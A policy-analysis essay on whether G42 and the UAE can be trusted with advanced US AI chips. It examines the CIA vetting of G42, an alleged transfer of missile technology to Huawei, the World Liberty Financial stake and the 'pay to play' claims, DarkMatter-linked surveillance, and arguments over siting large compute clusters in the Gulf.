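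US intelligence helped G42 change. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess whether the company could be trusted. According to The Jerusalem Post, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, Gannon studied its leaders, partners and security practices, then told the Emiratis what Washington wanted fixed. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* adds that he passed on hints about possible Chinese links that US intelligence had uncovered. He has since left the CIA and now helps connect American companies with Emirati officials.

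This worked well if the aim was to get Huawei out of Abu Dhabi. It is less useful as a test of G42's honesty, because a company that learns which of its links American spies have noticed can fix those and keep quiet about any others. There is no evidence that G42 did this, but its reforms mainly show that it responds to pressure.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised G42's monitoring plan, gave the fullest official reply at the same hearing in February 2026, when a Democratic congresswoman asked him about G42's Chinese ties. He said they had been severed "to the best of his knowledge", according to an AGBI report preserved in MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026). He cited "very thorough due diligence" and said the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to correct American concerns "when they were presented". His assurance therefore covered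 the problems that Washington had found and raised. Combs reports that he also said worries about China come up with a "vast majority of US partners", including Canada.

Membership in the Open Secure AI Alliance is irrelevant to these concerns. The alliance doesn't publicly ask members who supplies their hardware or who now holds the shares they used to own. Its tools are also open, so anyone can download them, including Huawei.

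### The missile report

On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei and that China had used it to improve two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. US officials believed the technology would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan.

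G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and questioned the motives of the newspaper's sources. The US government hasn't published the intelligence, so outsiders have only anonymous accounts and G42's denial. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Beijing, describes the newspaper's report as unconfirmed but recommends an intelligence review and says the administration should consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

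Even if the transfer happened, it is unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, or whether anyone broke the law. The legality may depend on where the technology came from, because G42 could have needed a US license to pass on American technology but might not have needed one for software it had developed itself. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff, describes it as "U.S. technology". But the headline of the Financial Times story that the report cites refers to "UAE technology", and Middle East Eye says the UAE may not have broken any laws. The Senate staff's wording therefore makes the allegation more damaging than the reporting supports.

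The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42 less than four weeks after the story appeared. Officials may have found the intelligence weak, decided that conduct from 2022 no longer mattered, or simply wanted the sale. They haven't publicly explained how they weighed the intelligence.

The allegation matters because it is the closest thing in G42's record to what Washington fears, which is valuable technology going from Abu Dhabi to the Chinese military. The alleged transfer predates G42's announced break with Chinese suppliers, so G42 could have argued that it had since reformed. It can't argue that while denying that the transfer took place, and it has no reason to if the denial is true.

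Neither chip tracking nor the alliance would catch another transfer of flight software to a customer. An employee can email software without moving any chips, and a deliberate transfer isn't the kind of incident that companies would report to SAFE, the alliance's proposed exchange.

### World Liberty Financial

Donald Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who soon became Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and two of Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Aryam Investment 1, a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, agreed to buy 49% of the company for $500 million. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, the Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

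The public didn't know about the stake when the United States and the UAE announced their chip framework in May 2025, or when G42 got its first approval that November. The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake on January 31, 2026.

Some G42 executives, as well as its chairman, were involved with World Liberty. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, joined World Liberty's board after the investment. Another executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while continuing to work at G42.

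The Trump family also benefited from a second Emirati deal. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. The issuer of a stablecoin backs each digital token with ordinary money, in this case one dollar, and can earn interest on that money. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% yield on $2 billion would produce $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the family.

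The Senate staff's report, published in June 2026, lists ten "policy actions" that benefited the UAE after the World Liberty investment:

| Date | Action | Directly about G42? |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | US investment reviewers clear G42's stake in the chip maker Cerebras | Yes |
| May 8, 2025 | The Treasury announces faster reviews for some foreign investors | No |
| May 13, 2025 | The Commerce Department drops the Biden-era limits on chip exports | No |
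| May 13, 2025 | The State Department approves a $1.4 billion arms sale | No |
| May 14, 2025 | The two governments reach a preliminary deal on 500,000 chips | Yes, for a fifth of them |
| May 29, 2025 | The securities regulator drops its case against Binance | No |
| October 22, 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | No |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commerce Department approves 35,000 chips for G42 | Yes |
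| January 22, 2026 | MGX gets 15% of TikTok's US business | No |
| February 23, 2026 | G42 announces its plan for monitoring US chips | Yes |

Some items on the list are weaker evidence than others. G42 made the last announcement itself, and it was offering to accept more oversight. The Senate staff reasonably object that this plan lets a company that wants chips help define the standards for getting them, but that has little to do with cryptocurrency. Dropping the Biden-era limits helped many other countries too. Favors that followed a payment show that a trade was possible, but to show that one took place, investigators would need evidence of an agreement, or at least of decisions that officials wouldn't otherwise have made. The report claims only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. Il Foglio reported that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat,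 went further in July and called the new rule on license-free chips "corrupt".

Helberg rejected the allegation at the February hearing. He said it presumed that the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't otherwise have got, which was "totally not true because we want to export AI chips". His reply has some force, because the Biden administration had already approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE, reportedly in late 2024, before the World Liberty deal. But it doesn't settle whether the money affected how many chips the UAE got, how soon or on what conditions.

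Trump has denied any conflict of interest over his gains from cryptocurrency, according to the video accompanying *Democrats prepare Trump financial investigations after $2.2 billion disclosure* (Deese, 2026). World Liberty says it follows all US laws, according to *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026).

No court, regulator or congressional committee is known to have found wrongdoing by anyone in these deals. TNW made the same point in September 2026, and the news since then has been of new accusations and planned inquiries:

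- In October a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty. The suit alleges that they profited from more than $2 billion in UAE-linked deals in violation of the Constitution.
- In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, so they will control the investigating committees from January 2027.
- On November 18 the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, Robert Garcia, told Eric Trump to preserve his records about World Liberty and related matters. The letter, published by House Oversight Democrats (2026), refers to "serious concerns" about payments in exchange for government action. It doesn't mention G42 or the UAE.

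Investigators will have some records to start from. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026) reports that in August World Liberty told a federal court that its chain of owners included two investment vehicles that led back to the UAE. WLFireside, a newsletter very critical of the company, concedes that MGX's $2 billion payment "doesn't prove anything was bought".

Starting in January, Democrats will be able to demand documents, about three months before G42's license-free access runs out on April 6. An official who extends that access can expect questions about World Liberty, and that could make an extension harder to get even if the investigators find nothing.

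The payments make the US government's approval weaker evidence that G42 wouldn't let a Chinese company use its chips, though they don't suggest that it would. Normally, an export license is a sign that officials have examined a buyer and judged the risk acceptable. When the buyer's chairman has put hundreds of millions of dollars into a business of the president's family, outsiders can't tell how much that judgment influenced the approval, even if every official acted properly.

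Joining a group that shares security software can't repair this distrust. If the US government agreed, G42 could help more by publishing the conditions of its US approvals, so that people could judge the terms without trusting the officials who set them.

### Surveillance

The surveillance allegations go back to DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati cybersecurity company. Wired's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, a profile of Sheikh Tahnoon, is one of the main accounts. As CSIS summarizes it, the government and DarkMatter spent years hacking and monitoring journalists, human rights activists and political opponents. DarkMatter broke up after a public scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. Peng Xiao had links to DarkMatter before he ran G42.

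Xiao also used to run a social media app. A New York Times report quoted by the Senate staff said American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Emirati government was using the app to track users' movements and conversations. Ithildin, an unsigned online dossier, identifies the app as ToTok and says a G42 subsidiary, Pax AI, stored its data, but those details need a better source. Wired reports that another G42 company, Presight AI, sold police surveillance software that resembled Chinese systems.

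The evidence is stronger against the UAE than against G42 as it is today. US prosecutors brought criminal charges under export control laws against three former operatives connected with the hacking, but not against G42. The claim about the app rests on intelligence assessments that the public can't read. Taking over a disgraced company's staff is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the staff kept doing the same work.

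G42's public answers have mostly been about China. Xiao gave little answer to questions in November 2023 about the New York Times investigation of him. Fortune (2023) reports that he said he hadn't finished reading it. G42 can point to its agreement with Microsoft, which has terms on data protection and responsible AI, and to Sheikh Tahnoon's acceptance of outside compliance checks, which NDTV mentions. But those checks came out of negotiations over American chips, and an auditor looking for Chinese customers may pay little attention to what Emirati customers are doing.

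Washington's approval shouldn't reassure a foreign ministry that is thinking of storing its records in Abu Dhabi, because G42's planned monitoring system is meant to find breaches of US export rules. Suppose an Emirati police force rents a Core42 cluster and uses it to search phone records for a journalist's sources. The system might show nothing wrong, because the chips are where they should be, the customer is who it claims to be, and no Chinese company is involved.

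Some of the alliance's tools, such as permission rules and logs for AI agents, are relevant to this problem, but the police force would write the rules and keep the logs. It would also have authorized everything its agent did, so there might be no unauthorized access to report to SAFE. The tools would make the surveillance system harder for outsiders to break into, but they would not help the journalist.

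### Whether large clusters belong in the Gulf

Some critics would object to the chip sales even if G42 had done nothing to cause distrust. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip export policy in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after the July rule that it would worsen a severe chip shortage and slow American AI development. Il Foglio reported that he also predicted the UAE would become the first real competitor to the big American cloud companies and a back door for China.

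The point about the shortage is hard to dispute while chips remain scarce, since a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi can't also go to Texas. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, has warned that there is no immediate solution. The prediction about competition is less certain. The 2025 framework set aside most of the UAE's chips for American companies, but the July rule doesn't limit G42's purchases, so G42's share could grow. The November rule on remote access now requires licenses for some of the back-door rentals that McGuire worried about, although smaller rentals and hidden owners remain a problem.

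Just Security objects more broadly that control over computing power may become one of the United States' most valuable bargaining tools. It expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and each new agreement would put more computing power where American authorities are less able to monitor it and intervene. It also says developers may find it harder to protect their models' weights from theft in those countries. Iranian missiles are a further, physical risk, which export rules cannot remove.

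Supporters of the sales reply that refusing to sell would push the UAE toward China. In July 2025, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the United States already had a hostile country on one side of the Persian Gulf and asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (The National, 2025). Microsoft and Nvidia made a similar argument when they lobbied against the Biden administration's limits, though both had products to sell. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that broad export controls have already given China more influence over AI in the Middle East and encouraged Beijing to build up its own chip industry.

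Whether the UAE can credibly threaten to turn to China depends on what China can offer. CSIS judged in early 2025 that China couldn't match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale. If that is still true, being turned away by Washington would leave the UAE with less computing power, probably of lower quality. The UAE could still buy more Chinese equipment for uses that don't need the best chips, and China's offer will presumably improve.

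G42 gave up Huawei because it wanted US technology that Washington was withholding, but this pressure worked only because the United States was willing to sell in the end. That is a good argument for selling chips on strict conditions, and a much weaker one for refusing permanently or for dropping the conditions once G42 has met them. CSIS came to a similar view, recommending that Washington support Microsoft's projects in the UAE and be cautious about the country's larger ambitions.

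A former senior US official told Middle East Eye in late 2025, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US". That may be right, but the arrangement doesn't require loyalty, only that the UAE keep believing American chips are worth more than anything it could gain by letting China use them, and that American officials can find out if it stops believing this.

Core42 replied to critics of the July rule on July 19, nine days after the rule took effect. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). At an event covered in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, he called for a "verified and viable trusted control regime" with export controls,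 cybersecurity and limits on who can access the machines.

There is a reasonable case for Al Kaissi's view. Only named recipients can get license-free chips, and Il Foglio notes that American control has shifted from advance approval to checks on users and sites by US officials in the Emirates. Officials who handle fewer applications may have more time for inspections. But inspectors can only discover a problem after the chips arrive, when it is too late for BIS to block them by refusing a license. The rule could strengthen security if it led to many more inspections, but so far there is no public evidence that it has. G42 has not yet shown publicly that it meets the standard Al Kaissi set with the word "verified".

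The alliance can do little to win over critics whose objections don't depend on how G42 behaves. Its campaign for open models may even add to their worries, because nobody can withdraw a model that G42 has already downloaded. As open models improve, a large cluster outside the United States becomes more useful to whoever controls it, and Washington has one fewer way to intervene.
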